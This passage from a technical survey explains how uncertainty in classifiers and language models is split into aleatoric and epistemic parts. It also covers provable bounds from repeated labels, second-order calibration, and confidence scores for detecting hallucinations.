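Mutual information is symmetric, so it also measures how much one toss is expected to reveal about θ. Under the split belief, one toss reveals θ exactly, while under the flat belief it leaves a wide distribution, Beta(2,1) or Beta(1,2). Mutual information is therefore a natural score for *active learning*, the task of choosing which inputs to label, where researchers call it BALD.

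An advantage of variance is that a user can compute it separately for each class. Sale and colleagues trained an ensemble on medical scans of patients with lymphoma, melanoma or lung cancer and of people without tumours. For one patient, both kinds of uncertainty were low for melanoma but high for lung cancer and lymphoma. A hospital could then ask a doctor to label more scans of those two cancers. With only a single overall score, it would have no reason to leave out melanoma.

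The distance score comes from Sale, Bengs and colleagues (2023), in *Second-Order Uncertainty Quantification*, who ask how far a belief is from the nearest belief that lacks a given kind of uncertainty. They measure this by the *Wasserstein distance*, the smallest average distance over which probability has to move to turn one distribution into another. The reference set for epistemic uncertainty contains every belief that puts all its weight on one θ. For aleatoric uncertainty, it contains every belief that puts all its weight on certain outcomes, such as θ = 0 and θ = 1. For total uncertainty, it contains only complete certainty about one outcome. With several classes, the three scores are

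total = 1 − max_k m_k, aleatoric = 1 − E[max_k θ_k], epistemic = ½ min_q E[Σ_k |θ_k − q_k|].

Removing the aleatoric part of the flat belief means moving each θ to the nearer end of the interval, an average distance of 0.25. Removing the epistemic part means moving each θ to 1/2, which is also 0.25 on average. For the split belief, the aleatoric distance is 0 and the epistemic distance is 0.5. The two parts need not add up to the total. If θ is uniform between 0.6 and 1, for example, the total is 0.2, the aleatoric part is 0.2 and the epistemic part is 0.1. With K classes, no score exceeds (K − 1)/K, so users can rescale the scores to compare problems with different numbers of classes. Sale, Bengs and colleagues intended the scores for any second-order distribution, especially Dirichlet outputs, but left systematic experiments to later work.

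### Choosing the loss to fit the task

Hofman, Sale and Hüllermeier (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification with Proper Scoring Rules*, start from a loss and derive all three scores from it. Let H_ℓ(θ) be the smallest expected loss that a forecaster who knows θ can achieve under the loss ℓ. Then

total = H_ℓ(m), aleatoric = E[H_ℓ(θ)], epistemic = H_ℓ(m) − E[H_ℓ(θ)].

Logarithmic loss gives the entropy scores, and squared error (the Brier score) gives the variance scores. *Zero-one loss*, which is 0 for a correct answer and 1 for a wrong one, gives the same total and aleatoric scores as the distance approach but a different epistemic score. For example, if θ is uniform between 0.6 and 1, heads is always the best guess, so learning θ would not prevent any mistakes and the epistemic score is 0.

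For selective prediction, Hofman and colleagues recommend the total score, computed with the loss that will be used to judge the answers. The choice of loss can affect the ranking when there are three classes, but not when there are two, because then all three totals rise as the mean approaches 1/2. Suppose a classifier gives the classes of one image mean probabilities of 0.5, 0.5 and 0, and those of another 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2. The entropies are 1 and 1.37 bits, so an entropy rule rejects the second image first. But according to these probabilities, choosing the most likely class would be wrong 50% of the time on the first image and only 40% on the second. A user who cares about the share of correct answers should therefore reject the first image before the second.

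The best score depends on the task. In experiments by Hofman and colleagues, mutual information was best at detecting unfamiliar inputs, and the epistemic score from zero-one loss was best for active learning. The latter is plausibly because the zero-one score ignores uncertainty that cannot change the predicted class, so the learner doesn't request labels for inputs where all the plausible models already predict the same class.

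### What the axioms require

Another way to choose a score is to list properties that any good score should have. Wimmer and colleagues proposed six. Some are uncontroversial, such as the requirement that epistemic uncertainty be zero when the learner is certain of θ. Three others are more open to dispute:

- **Maximal ignorance:** epistemic and total uncertainty are highest for the flat belief.
- **Growth with spread:** adding noise to θ without changing its mean does not lower epistemic or total uncertainty (weak version), or always raises them (strict version).
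- **Invariance to shifts:** moving the whole distribution of θ up or down leaves epistemic uncertainty unchanged.

No score can satisfy both strict growth with spread and maximal ignorance. Suppose we draw θ from the flat belief, toss a coin that lands heads with probability θ, and replace θ with 1 after heads and 0 after tails. For any given θ, the replacement equals θ on average, so this step adds noise without changing the mean, and the result is the split belief. Strict growth with spread therefore requires the split belief to have more epistemic uncertainty than the flat belief, while maximal ignorance requires the flat belief to have at least as much as the split belief. Under the weak version of growth with spread, the two beliefs would need equal scores to satisfy both requirements.

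Shift invariance has nothing to say about this pair, because the flat belief already fills the interval and cannot move. It does separate the scores in other cases:

| Property of the epistemic score, for two outcomes | Mutual information | Variance | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest for the flat belief | No | No | No |
| Grows with spread | Yes, strictly | Yes, strictly | Yes, but only weakly |
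| Unchanged by shifts | No | Yes | Yes |

If θ is uniform between 0.3 and 0.7, the mutual information is 0.04 bits. Moving the range to 0.6–1 raises it to 0.07 bits, although the variance stays at 0.013. The distance score meets only the weak version of growth with spread because some added noise leaves it unchanged. For example, the score is 0.3 both for a belief split evenly between 0.2 and 0.8 and for one split evenly among 0.1, 0.3, 0.7 and 0.9.

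Wimmer and colleagues stated that mutual information fails to grow with spread. In the *Second-Order Uncertainty Quantification* paper on variance, which shares its main title with the one on distances, Sale, Hofman and colleagues (2023) reply that this seems to be incorrect, and they are right. Adding noise leaves m, and so H(m), unchanged but lowers E[H(θ)] because entropy is strictly concave, so mutual information, the difference between the two, rises. Wimmer and colleagues' counterexample compares two beliefs with different means, 0.7 and 0.5, so the axiom does not apply to it. Their objection does hold for total entropy, which depends only on the mean and so cannot grow strictly with spread. Total variance has the same limitation.

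Sale, Bengs and colleagues revised the list of conditions so that epistemic uncertainty must be highest for the split belief and total uncertainty must be highest for the flat belief. Their total score meets the second condition only by a tie, because the flat belief gets the same total as every other belief with mean 1/2.

Wimmer and colleagues also question whether aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty should add up to total uncertainty. A learner who has seen no data should arguably have the highest possible total and epistemic uncertainty. If both scores have the same maximum and the parts add up, the learner's aleatoric uncertainty must be zero, even though the coin may well be fair. They suggest that total minus epistemic uncertainty is at best a lower bound on the true aleatoric uncertainty. In three of their four experiments with growing training sets, the estimated aleatoric uncertainty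 started high, then fell, although the data had not become less ambiguous. The estimate depends on the learner's belief, so it is poor when that belief is poor.

The case for maximal ignorance assumes that the flat belief is complete ignorance, which is doubtful because a flat density already implies exact probabilities for θ. Wimmer and colleagues themselves note that a learner who knows nothing and one who knows that all values of θ are equally common would have the same flat density. The split belief leaves fewer hypotheses open, but their predictions for the next toss differ more. "More ignorant" can mean having more open hypotheses or having predictions that differ more, and a forecaster who will be penalized for errors on the next toss should care about the difference in predictions.

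### Axioms as choices of loss

Alamri, Caprio and Brown (2026), in *Subjective Risk Decomposition*, argue that uncertainty measures need no axioms of their own because they follow from the choice of model and loss. They evaluate a model by its *subjective risk*: the model generates outcomes, and the loss scores the true probability against them. For a coin with true chance p and squared error, the expected risk is

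(m − p)² + Var(θ) + E[θ(1 − θ)].

The last two terms are the usual epistemic and aleatoric parts. The first is a bias, and computing it requires knowing p. If p is 0.7, the terms are 0.04, 0.083 and 0.167 for the flat belief, and 0.04, 0.25 and 0 for the split belief, so the total is 0.29 in both cases. With logarithmic loss, the same method gives mutual information as the epistemic part and expected entropy as the aleatoric part.

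The approach lets the user choose the loss, but the split belief has more epistemic uncertainty than the flat belief under every strictly proper loss. For each such loss, H_ℓ is strictly concave, so adding noise that preserves the mean always raises the epistemic part. Anyone who requires epistemic uncertainty to be greatest at the flat belief therefore has to give up loss-based scores of this kind.

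Requiring shift invariance also amounts to choosing a loss. For a narrow belief about θ, the epistemic part is approximately −½ H_ℓ″(m) · Var(θ). For a given variance, this is the same at every m only if H_ℓ″ is constant, which is true of squared error but not of logarithmic loss. With logarithmic loss, a given small variance counts about 25 times as much around θ = 0.01 as around θ = 0.5. That makes sense for a rare disease, where risks of 0.1% and 2% call for different treatment. It makes less sense if the user's loss is squared error.

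Choosing a loss does not fully determine the epistemic score. Alamri and colleagues list five scores that all use the Kullback–Leibler divergence and differ only in what they compare and in which order. Three of them can be infinite; the expected pairwise divergence, for instance, is infinite if one network in an ensemble gives zero probability to an outcome to which another gives positive probability. Alamri and colleagues regard mutual information as one of two standard versions because it is the variance term of a bias–variance decomposition and is always finite for a fixed number of classes.

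They also show that the same disagreement can count as epistemic or aleatoric uncertainty. The outputs of the five networks, 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, have a variance of 0.08. If a hospital will use one of the networks, chosen at random, the 0.08 is uncertainty about which model it will get. If the hospital will use the average of all five, the model is fixed, and the 0.08 becomes part of the ordinary variance of a 50% prediction. In a further decomposition over repeated training sets, disagreement within the ensemble is subtracted and counts as useful diversity.

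### The dispute over the split itself

Bickford Smith and colleagues (2024) doubt that two categories are enough. In *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, they point out that researchers use "aleatoric" for at least four quantities: the randomness in the training data, the randomness in the test data, the average entropy of the plausible models' predictions, and the entropy that would remain in the model's prediction after infinite data. These can all differ, especially if the model is wrong.

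Their alternative also begins with a decision and a loss. It defines uncertainty as the expected loss of the best action under the model's current beliefs, and the reducible part as the amount by which new data are expected to lower that loss. Calculating the reducible part requires a loss, a learning method and a policy for collecting data, but the standard formulas do not include a policy.

On this view, mutual information is only an estimate of the long-run reduction in entropy, and it can be far off. Under the flat belief, the estimated reduction is 0.28 bits. If the coin is fair, unlimited tosses will leave the entropy at 1 bit. If θ is 0.9, they will reduce it by 0.53 bits. The estimate is correct only on average over coins drawn from the flat belief. In simulations with simple models and exact Bayesian updating, Bickford Smith and colleagues found that mutual information tracked the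 information gained about the parameters from the next observation better than it tracked the long-run fall in predictive entropy. This may explain why it works well in active learning, which usually looks only a step or so ahead.

*Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) proves a consequence of the missing policy, that epistemic uncertainty cannot be defined both as mutual information and as the part that vanishes with more training data. Suppose that a hidden switch, equally likely to be on or off, completely determines an outcome, and that the ordinary data carry no information about the switch. The learner then has the split belief. The mutual information stays at 1 bit however many ordinary examples arrive, but a single observation of another kind would remove it. A hospital that collects more scans of the same kind could be in this position if only a blood test would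 settle the diagnosis.

Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025), in *Position*, use the split belief to show that definitions of epistemic uncertainty contradict each other. The belief's epistemic uncertainty is maximal if the term means disagreement between plausible models, and close to minimal if it means the number of plausible models. If it means distance from the training data, the uncertainty depends on where those data lie. They find a similar conflict over aleatoric uncertainty when a straight line is fitted to curved data. Changing the model could reduce the remaining error, so the error is irreducible only if the model must be a straight line.

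Some researchers do not think the distinction between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty has failed. *JUCAL* emphasises what the definitions have in common, rather than how they differ, as Kirchhof and colleagues do. It treats epistemic uncertainty as ignorance of the outcome's true distribution given the input. Alamri and colleagues cite a 2026 paper by Sale and others that defends the distinction and attributes the problems to current mathematical tools. Both views are reasonable for a classifier with a fixed set of inputs, because "given the input" then has a definite meaning.

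### Language models in conversation

That meaning is harder to define in a conversation, because the input grows with every message. Kirchhof and colleagues argue that this makes the split between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty a poor fit for conversational language models. For example, uncertainty from an ambiguous question looks aleatoric, but the model can reduce it by asking what the user meant. Uncertainty from a gap in knowledge looks epistemic, though it can remain if a search fails to fill the gap.

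Suppose a user asks for a tax rate without naming the country, and two countries with different rates are equally likely. A model that has learned both rates has 1 bit of aleatoric uncertainty about the right answer, and asking the user which country they mean would remove it. If the user does name the country but the model treats two possible rates as equally likely, the 1 bit is epistemic. Searching the web would probably remove it, but asking the user probably would not. Both labels are correct, but they aren't enough to determine what the model should do. The model could instead choose by comparing how much each available action is expected to reduce its uncertainty, which is close to what Bickford Smith and colleagues propose.

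Kirchhof and colleagues recommend research on three topics: uncertainty from incomplete requests, follow-up questions that reduce it, and ways to express doubt in words, including its causes and what would resolve it. They accept that numerical scores and the traditional split remain useful in some areas. *Uncertainty Quantification in LLM Agents* (Oh, Park and colleagues, 2026) reports that most research on language models still concerns single questions and answers. It adds that an agent's uncertainty changes over the course of a task and comes from different sources, such as users and software tools, and that detailed benchmarks for measuring it are lacking.

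## Provable bounds from one label and from repeated labels

With only one label per input and no assumptions about the data, no method can guarantee a useful bound on the error of a predicted probability near one half. Two labels per input are enough to measure how much the true probabilities vary among inputs with the same prediction, and more of the distribution of those probabilities can be estimated with more labels. These guarantees hold on average over groups of inputs, and some require far more labels than researchers usually collect.

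### Identical data from different truths

When each scan has only one label, no analysis of the labels can distinguish the ambiguous batch, where θ is always 1/2, from the mixed batch, where θ is 0 or 1 equally often. In both batches, every possible sequence of n labels for n different scans has probability (1/2)^n.

*Is distribution-free inference possible for binary regression?* (Barber, 2020) turns this into a limit on confidence intervals. A method receives n labelled inputs and outputs an interval for the θ of a new input. The interval must contain θ for at least 95% of new inputs on average, whatever the data distribution. The limit applies when inputs practically never repeat, as with photographs or scans.

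For the ambiguous batch, the interval's expected length must be at least 0.95. To see why, let f(s) be the probability that the interval contains s. The guarantee must also hold for a batch in which half of the scans have θ = s and half have θ = 1 − s. That batch produces the same data, so the interval behaves the same way, and its coverage there is [f(s) + f(1 − s)]/2. This coverage must be at least 0.95 for every s, and its average over all s from 0 to 1 equals the interval's expected length. A method that ignores the data can match this bound by outputting the whole range from 0 to 1 in 95% of cases and an empty set in the rest.

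If every input has the same true probability t, with t at most 1/2, and the interval may miss θ with probability a below 1/2, Barber's minimum expected length is 1 − a/(2t) when a is below t and t/(2a) otherwise. For 95% coverage, this gives:

| True probability of every input | Minimum expected length |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.95 |
| 0.2 | 0.875 |
| 0.1 | 0.75 |
| 0.05 | 0.5 |
| 0.01 | 0.1 |

The formula does not include the number of training examples, so more data cannot reduce these lengths. Barber also constructs a method whose intervals approach these lengths as the data grow, provided some learning algorithm can estimate θ accurately. Short intervals are therefore possible when outcomes are nearly certain, but not when their probabilities are near 1/2.

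Assuming that θ changes only gradually between inputs can remove the limit, because the labels of nearby inputs then work almost like repeated labels for one input. With d input dimensions, the error of a nearest-neighbour estimate then falls roughly in proportion to n^(−1/(d+2)). Halving the error takes 8 times as much data in one dimension and about 4,000 times as much in ten. A photograph has thousands of pixels, so the assumption helps only if realistic photographs vary in far fewer ways than their pixels allow.

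### What single labels can still guarantee

Bayesian inference has its own guarantee, called *consistency*. If the prior includes the function that gives the correct θ for every input, and the computation is accurate, the posterior concentrates on that function as data accumulate. Ahdritz and colleagues point out that in practice it is usually impossible to verify the first condition or meet the second with a large network.

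When the condition fails, more data can concentrate the posterior around a wrong value. Suppose a model assumes that all scans in the mixed batch share one θ and starts from Beta(1,1). After 500 answers of "cast" and 500 of "no cast", its posterior is Beta(501,501), with mean 1/2 and standard deviation 0.016, but every scan's actual θ is either 0 or 1. Johnson and colleagues produced a similar failure with a large simulated dataset in which θ varied quickly in one region and slowly elsewhere. An ensemble and a Gaussian process classifier gave low uncertainty estimates in the region where they fitted badly.

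*PAC-Bayes bounds*, which David McAllester introduced in the late 1990s, do not require the prior to include the truth. Let P be a prior over networks, fixed before training, and let Q be any distribution over networks chosen afterwards. For a loss between 0 and 1, a common form of the bound holds with probability at least 1 − δ over the training data:

average loss on new data ≤ average training loss + √[(KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√n/δ)) / (2n)].

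With 10,000 examples, a divergence of 500 and δ = 0.05, the last term is 0.16. The bound limits the loss on labels, though, and for squared error the expected loss of a prediction p is

(p − θ)² + θ(1 − θ).

Only the first term is the error of the probability. If the total is bounded by 0.02, the average squared error of the probabilities is also at most 0.02, because the second term cannot be negative. But a network that outputs 1/2 for every scan has a loss of 0.25 in both batches, even though its probabilities are exactly right in the ambiguous batch and off by 1/2, the largest possible error for that prediction, in the mixed one. As with Barber's intervals, the guarantee is informative only where the outcomes are nearly certain.

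Conformal prediction instead guarantees that a set of possible answers will contain the actual answer at a chosen rate. When θ = 1/2, a set with one answer contains the actual answer half the time, so 95% coverage requires including both answers for at least 90% of scans, even if θ is known exactly. Barber concludes that covering the actual answer is not a meaningful goal when labels are this noisy.

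Researchers can test Hoarau's epistemic calibration with one label per input. The condition constrains only the mean of a second-order distribution, although one version of it appears to check the variance too. In that version, the average squared difference between the outcome frequency r and random draws from the distribution should equal the distribution's variance. But for any distribution with mean m, that average is

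(r − m)² + variance,

so the test succeeds whenever r = m, however wrong the variance is. Its practical use is to check the mean separately for inputs with different reported spreads, which an ordinary calibration test would pool.

In the statistics blog post *Calibration “resolves” epistemic uncertainty*, Jessica (2024) writes that someone who acts only on a calibrated prediction can do no better than to treat it as the true probability, but that there seems to be no ground truth for checking a second-order prediction. One of Ahdritz's co-authors replied in the comments that some settings do have a ground truth. For example, several people can label the same image, and a large network can generate many answers to the same question for a small network to learn from.

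### Two labels per input

Suppose two doctors judge each scan independently. The table gives the expected results for three batches of 1,000 scans, all with the same overall share of "cast" answers.

| Batch | Both say "cast" | Doctors disagree | Both say "no cast" | Variance of θ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous (θ = 1/2) | 250 | 500 | 250 | 0 |
| Half with θ = 0.3, half with θ = 0.7 | 290 | 420 | 290 | 0.04 |
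| Mixed (θ = 0 or 1) | 500 | 0 | 500 | 0.25 |

For a scan with a given θ, the probability that both doctors say "cast" is θ². Averaged over the batch, it is E[θ²]. If the two answers were unrelated across the batch, it would be m², where m is the mean of θ. The difference is

P(Y₁ = 1, Y₂ = 1) − P(Y₁ = 1) · P(Y₂ = 1) = E[θ²] − m² = Var(θ).

With more classes, the same calculation for classes i and j gives the covariance of θ_i and θ_j. The two labels are independent for any one scan but correlated across a group of scans with different θ, and their covariance across the group is the epistemic variance.

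Johnson and colleagues train a network to predict both labels at once. For ten classes it outputs a ten-by-ten table of probabilities, and training minimises the usual logarithmic loss on the observed pairs. They prove that calibrated pair predictions yield a second-order calibrated mean and covariance, and that every such mean and covariance corresponds to exactly one calibrated pair prediction. The earlier proof that no strictly proper loss exists for second-order predictions does not apply, because it assumed one label at a time.

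They explain the method as a form of cheating. A student who does not know an answer can improve a guess by looking at somebody else's, while an expert gains nothing from looking. Let p(y) be the predicted probability of answer y, and p(y | y) the probability after the network sees that another respondent gave y. The estimated variance is

V(y) = p(y) · [p(y | y) − p(y)].

In the mixed batch, seeing one answer of "cast" should raise the prediction from 0.5 to 1, so V is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. In the ambiguous batch, the prediction should stay at 0.5, so V is 0.

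### Confidence intervals for the true probability

If the pair predictions are calibrated, V equals the average squared error of p(y) among inputs that receive the same output. By Chebyshev's inequality, the true probability then differs from p(y) by √(V/β) or more for at most a fraction β of those inputs. For example, if the network outputs 50% with V = 0.001 for a large group of scans, setting β = 0.05 gives an interval of ±0.14, so at least 95% of the scans have a true probability between about 0.36 and 0.64.

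The interval is wide because it assumes nothing about the shape of the distribution of θ. If θ followed a bell curve with the same variance, ±0.06 would be enough. But the wider interval is necessary in the worst case, where 95% of the scans have θ = 1/2 and the rest lie 0.14 away. For a 50% prediction and β = 0.05, the interval covers the whole range from 0 to 1 once V reaches 0.0125 (a standard deviation of 0.11). The variance of the group with θ = 0.3 or 0.7 is well above that.

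A real network is never perfectly calibrated. For two classes, Johnson and colleagues correct for this with a separate calibration set of pairs. Let p be the predicted probability of "cast" for a scan. The two labels are independent given θ, so

E[(Y₁ − p)(Y₂ − p)] = (θ − p)².

The product on the left uses only observed labels, but its average equals the squared error of the prediction. When p = 1/2, the product is +1/4 if the doctors agree and −1/4 if they disagree, so its average is 0 in the ambiguous batch and 1/4 in the mixed batch. Unlike the variance of θ, the average product also includes errors in the mean. If every scan had θ = 0.8, a prediction of 1/2 would give an average product of 0.09.

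The correction divides each product by the network's variance estimate V, or by a small cut-off ε if V is lower. It then computes an upper confidence limit γ for the average of these ratios. The new interval is ±√(γ · max(V, ε)/β), which is valid for any network and any distribution of the data. A poor variance estimate widens the interval but does not invalidate it. For example, if a network outputs zero variance for the mixed batch and ε = 0.001, the average ratio is 250 and the interval covers every possible θ.

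Small cut-offs require large calibration sets. With ε = 0.001, Hoeffding's inequality, the standard one for bounded averages, requires about 7 million pairs to limit the sampling error in the average ratio to 1. Methods that adapt to the variance of the ratios require far fewer. Johnson and colleagues used a million simulated pairs to illustrate the procedure.

### A test with 50 labels per image

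CIFAR-10H contains the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10, each with at least 50 independent human labels. The share of people who choose each class is a good estimate of the true probability, so researchers can measure a prediction's error directly. Johnson and colleagues first trained all their networks on other CIFAR-10 images with three labels each. They then used half of CIFAR-10H for further training and tuning and the other half for testing. The competing methods were trained on the same two labels per image but treated them as separate examples.

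| Method | Calibration error of the variance | Average reported variance | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pair prediction, SNGP network | 0.009 | 0.054 | 0.052 |
| Pair prediction, ordinary network | 0.018 | 0.052 | 0.068 |
| Ensemble of eight networks | 0.039 | 0.014 | 0.053 |
| SNGP network alone | 0.048 | 0.005 | 0.052 |
| Epinet | 0.056 | 0.015 | 0.071 |
| One network, assuming no ambiguity | 0.076 | 0.142 | 0.065 |
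| Evidential deep learning | 0.377 | 0.053 | 0.430 |

The figures are sums over the ten classes. An SNGP network approximates a Gaussian process in its last layer, and an epinet estimates uncertainty from how its output varies with an extra random input. The ensemble predicted the label shares about as accurately as the best pair model, but its estimate of its squared error was only about a quarter of the actual value. Evidential deep learning scored very poorly mainly because its predictions had about eight times the ensemble's squared error.

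In a harder version of the task, the researchers added classes and scrambled the central pixels of each image. The ensemble's squared error rose from 0.053 to 0.148, but its estimated variance stayed at 0.014. The best pair model estimated a variance of 0.153, close to its actual error of 0.150. This is strong evidence that pairs carry information that disagreement between networks does not capture. Still, the pair models were not perfectly calibrated. Some overfitted and produced negative variances, which are impossible, until the researchers added a penalty for them.

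### More than two labels

Two labels per scan determine only the mean and variance of θ in a group, so they cannot distinguish the uniform distribution from the even split between 0.21 and 0.79. Three labels cannot either, because both distributions are symmetric around 1/2. With four labels, the doctors are divided two against two on 20% of scans in the uniform group but only about 17% in the other.

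Ahdritz and colleagues generalise the pair method to k-snapshots. A predictor is *kth-order calibrated* if its predicted distribution of k-snapshots matches the actual one in every group of inputs for which it gives the same output. For k = 1 this is ordinary calibration, for k = 2 it is essentially second-order calibration, and as k grows it approaches higher-order calibration.

Ahdritz and colleagues prove that if a network is higher-order calibrated, the expected entropy E[H(θ)] computed from its output equals the average true entropy of the labels in the group. The mutual information then equals the average Kullback–Leibler divergence of the true label distributions from their group mean. Both results hold because under higher-order calibration the predicted and actual distributions of θ are the same, so any average computed from one equals the same average computed from the other.

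They also prove a converse, that a predictor must be higher-order calibrated if its estimated aleatoric uncertainty is correct for every concave measure of uncertainty. Being correct only for measures that treat all classes alike, such as entropy, is not sufficient. For example, if every image has one clear label and a network is always certain of a wrong one, its estimate of zero aleatoric uncertainty is still correct under any such measure.

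Pairs of labels (k = 2) are enough to determine the variance version of the split, because the average of θ(1 − θ) depends only on E[θ] and E[θ²]. For the entropy version, the k required by Ahdritz and colleagues' theorem grows roughly as (1/ε)^1.4, where ε is the desired accuracy, and the calibration error the theorem allows shrinks exponentially as k increases.

Additional labels can also narrow the confidence intervals. Chebyshev's inequality uses the variance, but a similar inequality uses the fourth central moment, which requires four labels per input to estimate. If the values of θ follow a bell curve with variance 0.001, the 95% interval shrinks from ±0.14 to ±0.09.

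### How many labels the theorems require

Ahdritz and colleagues' procedure can start from any trained classifier. It groups inputs by the classifier's output and collects snapshots in each group. It then converts each snapshot into label shares, and the collection of these shares becomes the second-order distribution for every input in the group.

The shares vary more than θ does. In the ambiguous batch with k = 2, they are 0, 1/2 and 1 for 25%, 50% and 25% of the scans, with a variance of 0.125, although the variance of θ is zero. A theorem bounds this effect: a kth-order calibration error of ε implies a higher-order calibration error of at most

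ε + |Y|/(2√k),

where |Y| is the number of classes. The error is the Wasserstein distance between the predicted and actual distributions. Here the distance between two sets of class probabilities is the sum of their absolute differences, so the error never exceeds 2.

By another theorem, 2(M ln 2 + ln(1/δ))/ε² snapshots, each from a different input, are enough to keep ε below a chosen value with confidence 1 − δ. Here M is the number of possible snapshots, ignoring the order of the labels. The table uses ε = 0.1 and 95% confidence.

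| Classes | Labels per input, k | Error term \|Y\|/(2√k) | Snapshots per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 0.71 | 1,000 |
| 2 | 50 | 0.14 | 7,700 |
| 10 | 2 | 3.5 (no information) | 8,200 |
| 10 | 50 | 0.71 | 1.7 trillion |

For yes-or-no questions, these numbers are demanding but achievable. For ten classes and 50 labels per image, the error term is still more than a third of the maximum, and the number of snapshots is impractically large. Both formulas are pessimistic. The error term treats every class as if its probability were 1/2, which cannot be true of ten classes at once. Bounding the classes jointly replaces |Y|/2 with √(|Y| − 1) and lowers the ten-class figure from 0.71 to 0.42.

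The procedure worked better in practice than these bounds suggest. Ahdritz and colleagues trained a classifier on 45,000 CIFAR-10 images with one label each. They sorted the CIFAR-10H images into 100 groups by the most likely class and its probability, then used half of the images for calibration and half for testing. The error in the estimated aleatoric entropy fell as k increased, with a clear gain beyond k = 2. The theorem does not guarantee this result, because each group had about 50 calibration images on average, far fewer than the 8,200 that the theorem requires at k = 2.

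The images with the largest epistemic share were mostly easy for people but unusual, such as objects seen from odd angles or cropped closely. Those with the largest aleatoric share were mostly blurred or otherwise unclear. A few, including one of a cat in a person's arms, looked clear to the researchers, but annotators had still disagreed about them.

### Groups, independence and hidden outcomes

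Each of these guarantees applies to a group of inputs. As with ordinary calibration, a network that ignored the scan could be perfectly higher-order calibrated but useless for making decisions about a patient. An average can also be correct only because errors cancel, for instance if the reported variance is too small for children and too large for adults with the same output.

The mix of inputs must stay the same too. Suppose half of the scans in a group are ambiguous, a quarter clearly show that a cast is needed, and a quarter clearly show that it is not. The variance of θ is then 0.125. If a new clinic sends only the clear scans, the mean is still 1/2 but the variance doubles to 0.25, and the network's old output understates it. The guarantee also doesn't cover inputs that an attacker has altered.

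Repeated labels must also be independent. If the second doctor copies the first on 20% of scans and judges the rest independently, the pair method gives a variance of 0.2 × θ(1 − θ) even when all scans have the same θ. For the ambiguous batch, that is a variance of 0.05 (a standard deviation of 0.22), when the true variance is zero. Annotators who discuss cases or share a misleading guideline would have a similar effect.

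Sometimes the labels are opinions about a hidden fact. Suppose each bone in the mixed batch either needs a cast or does not, and each doctor is right 90% of the time. The share of doctors who say "cast" is then 0.9 for bones that need one and 0.1 for the rest, so the pair method assigns 0.16 of the total variance of 0.25 to epistemic uncertainty and 0.09 to ambiguity. This split correctly describes the doctors' answers, but whether a given bone needs a cast is not ambiguous.

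*Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) addresses such hidden labels. If a doctor says "cast" for a share a of the bones that do not need one and a share b of those that do, replacing each label A with (A − a)/(b − a) gives the correct frequency on average. The paper uses this correction to estimate the ordinary calibration error from unreliable labels when the doctors' error rates are known or available from other data. The correction does not turn opinions into repeated outcomes. Ahdritz and colleagues give health outcomes as their example of data without snapshots, because each outcome occurs only once per patient.

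### Recalibrating a continuous output

Most networks output continuous numbers, so two inputs rarely receive exactly the same mean and variance. Ahdritz and colleagues therefore sort outputs into fixed bins. Ciosek and colleagues add a little random noise, drawn from a bell-shaped distribution of width h, to the reported mean and variance. This makes the relation between output and true probability smooth enough to estimate. Without bins, noise or a similar restriction, the error in estimating calibration may not shrink with more data.

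The next step is to fit two smooth curves to a set of labelled pairs. One predicts the first label from the noisy outputs, which estimates E[θ], and the other predicts the product of the two labels, which estimates E[θ²]. Subtracting the square of the first estimate from the second gives a corrected variance. Ciosek and colleagues call this *second-order Platt scaling*, after a standard method for recalibrating ordinary probabilities. They prove that the remaining calibration error falls almost as fast as 1/√n with n pairs, and that no estimator of the calibration error can improve on that rate.

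The constants in this result are large. For h = 1/16 and 10,000 pairs, the polynomial in the theorem has about 140,000 coefficients, so the bound is uninformative at that size. The experiments use simpler polynomials and a different fitting method, which the theorem does not cover. The method still worked well on simulated data. In an ensemble of 20 networks, each trained on the same 24 examples, recalibration with 20,000 pairs raised the correlation between the reported and true variance from 0.10 to 0.74 and reduced the calibration error from 0.37 to 0.04.

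Another simulation shows why the size of the variance matters as well as its ranking. A clinic can refer borderline patients to specialists at a cost of 0.06 each. Referral is worthwhile only for patients with one of two hidden conditions, whose θ is 0.12 or 0.88. The uncorrected network gave these patients a higher variance than the ambiguous ones, but the variance was still too small. When the clinic required an expected gain above about 0.06, it referred none of these patients using the uncorrected scores, but came close to the best possible result using the recalibrated scores.

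Ciosek and colleagues also used real labels from 300 weather-related items with 20 votes each. The task was to find the items on which two new voters would disagree. Among the top 5% of items, second-order scaling found 46 disagreements per 100, compared with 31 for a version that corrects only the mean and 50 for a method that knows the vote shares. But the researchers constructed the uncertainty scores artificially so that neither the mean nor the variance was informative alone. The test supports the recalibration step but doesn't show how often real networks produce such scores.

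### Language models

A language model can word a correct answer in many ways, so a low probability for one sentence does not mean that the sentence is likely to be wrong. Johnson and colleagues use pairs to separate these cases. They define a *statistical hallucination* as an answer that the true process would never give, which means that its true probability is zero. Their confidence score is

C(y) = p(y) / p(y | y).

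If the model is calibrated on pairs, an answer y is a statistical hallucination with probability at most 1 − C(y). Across questions the model does not distinguish, p(y) is the mean of θ_y and p(y) · p(y | y) is the mean of θ_y². A variable that is never negative exceeds zero with probability at least the square of its mean divided by the mean of its square. For θ_y, this ratio is p(y) / p(y | y), which is C(y).

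Suppose a model must name a digit of π and gives each of the ten digits a probability of 0.1. If it is shown another respondent's answer of "7", it should raise the probability of "7" to 1, so C is 0.1 and the answer "7" may be wrong up to 90% of the time. Now suppose the model has learned the digit and gives a particular correct sentence a probability of 0.05. Seeing that sentence from another respondent should leave its probability at 0.05, so C is 1. If the calibration holds, a system that answers only when C is at least 0.95 has a hallucination rate of at most 5%.

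Johnson and colleagues tested this on a small language model with 19 million parameters, trained on pairs of true statements about digits of π. They sampled 120 statements for each of the first 3,000 digits. The share of false statements was usually slightly below 1 − C, as the bound requires. But C sometimes exceeded 1, which is impossible for a calibrated model. In rare cases it reached 10,000 or more, usually after a malformed statement. They therefore recommend filtering by how far C is from 1 in either direction. With this filter, the model could answer more often at a lower error rate than with filters based on probability or on agreement between several samples.

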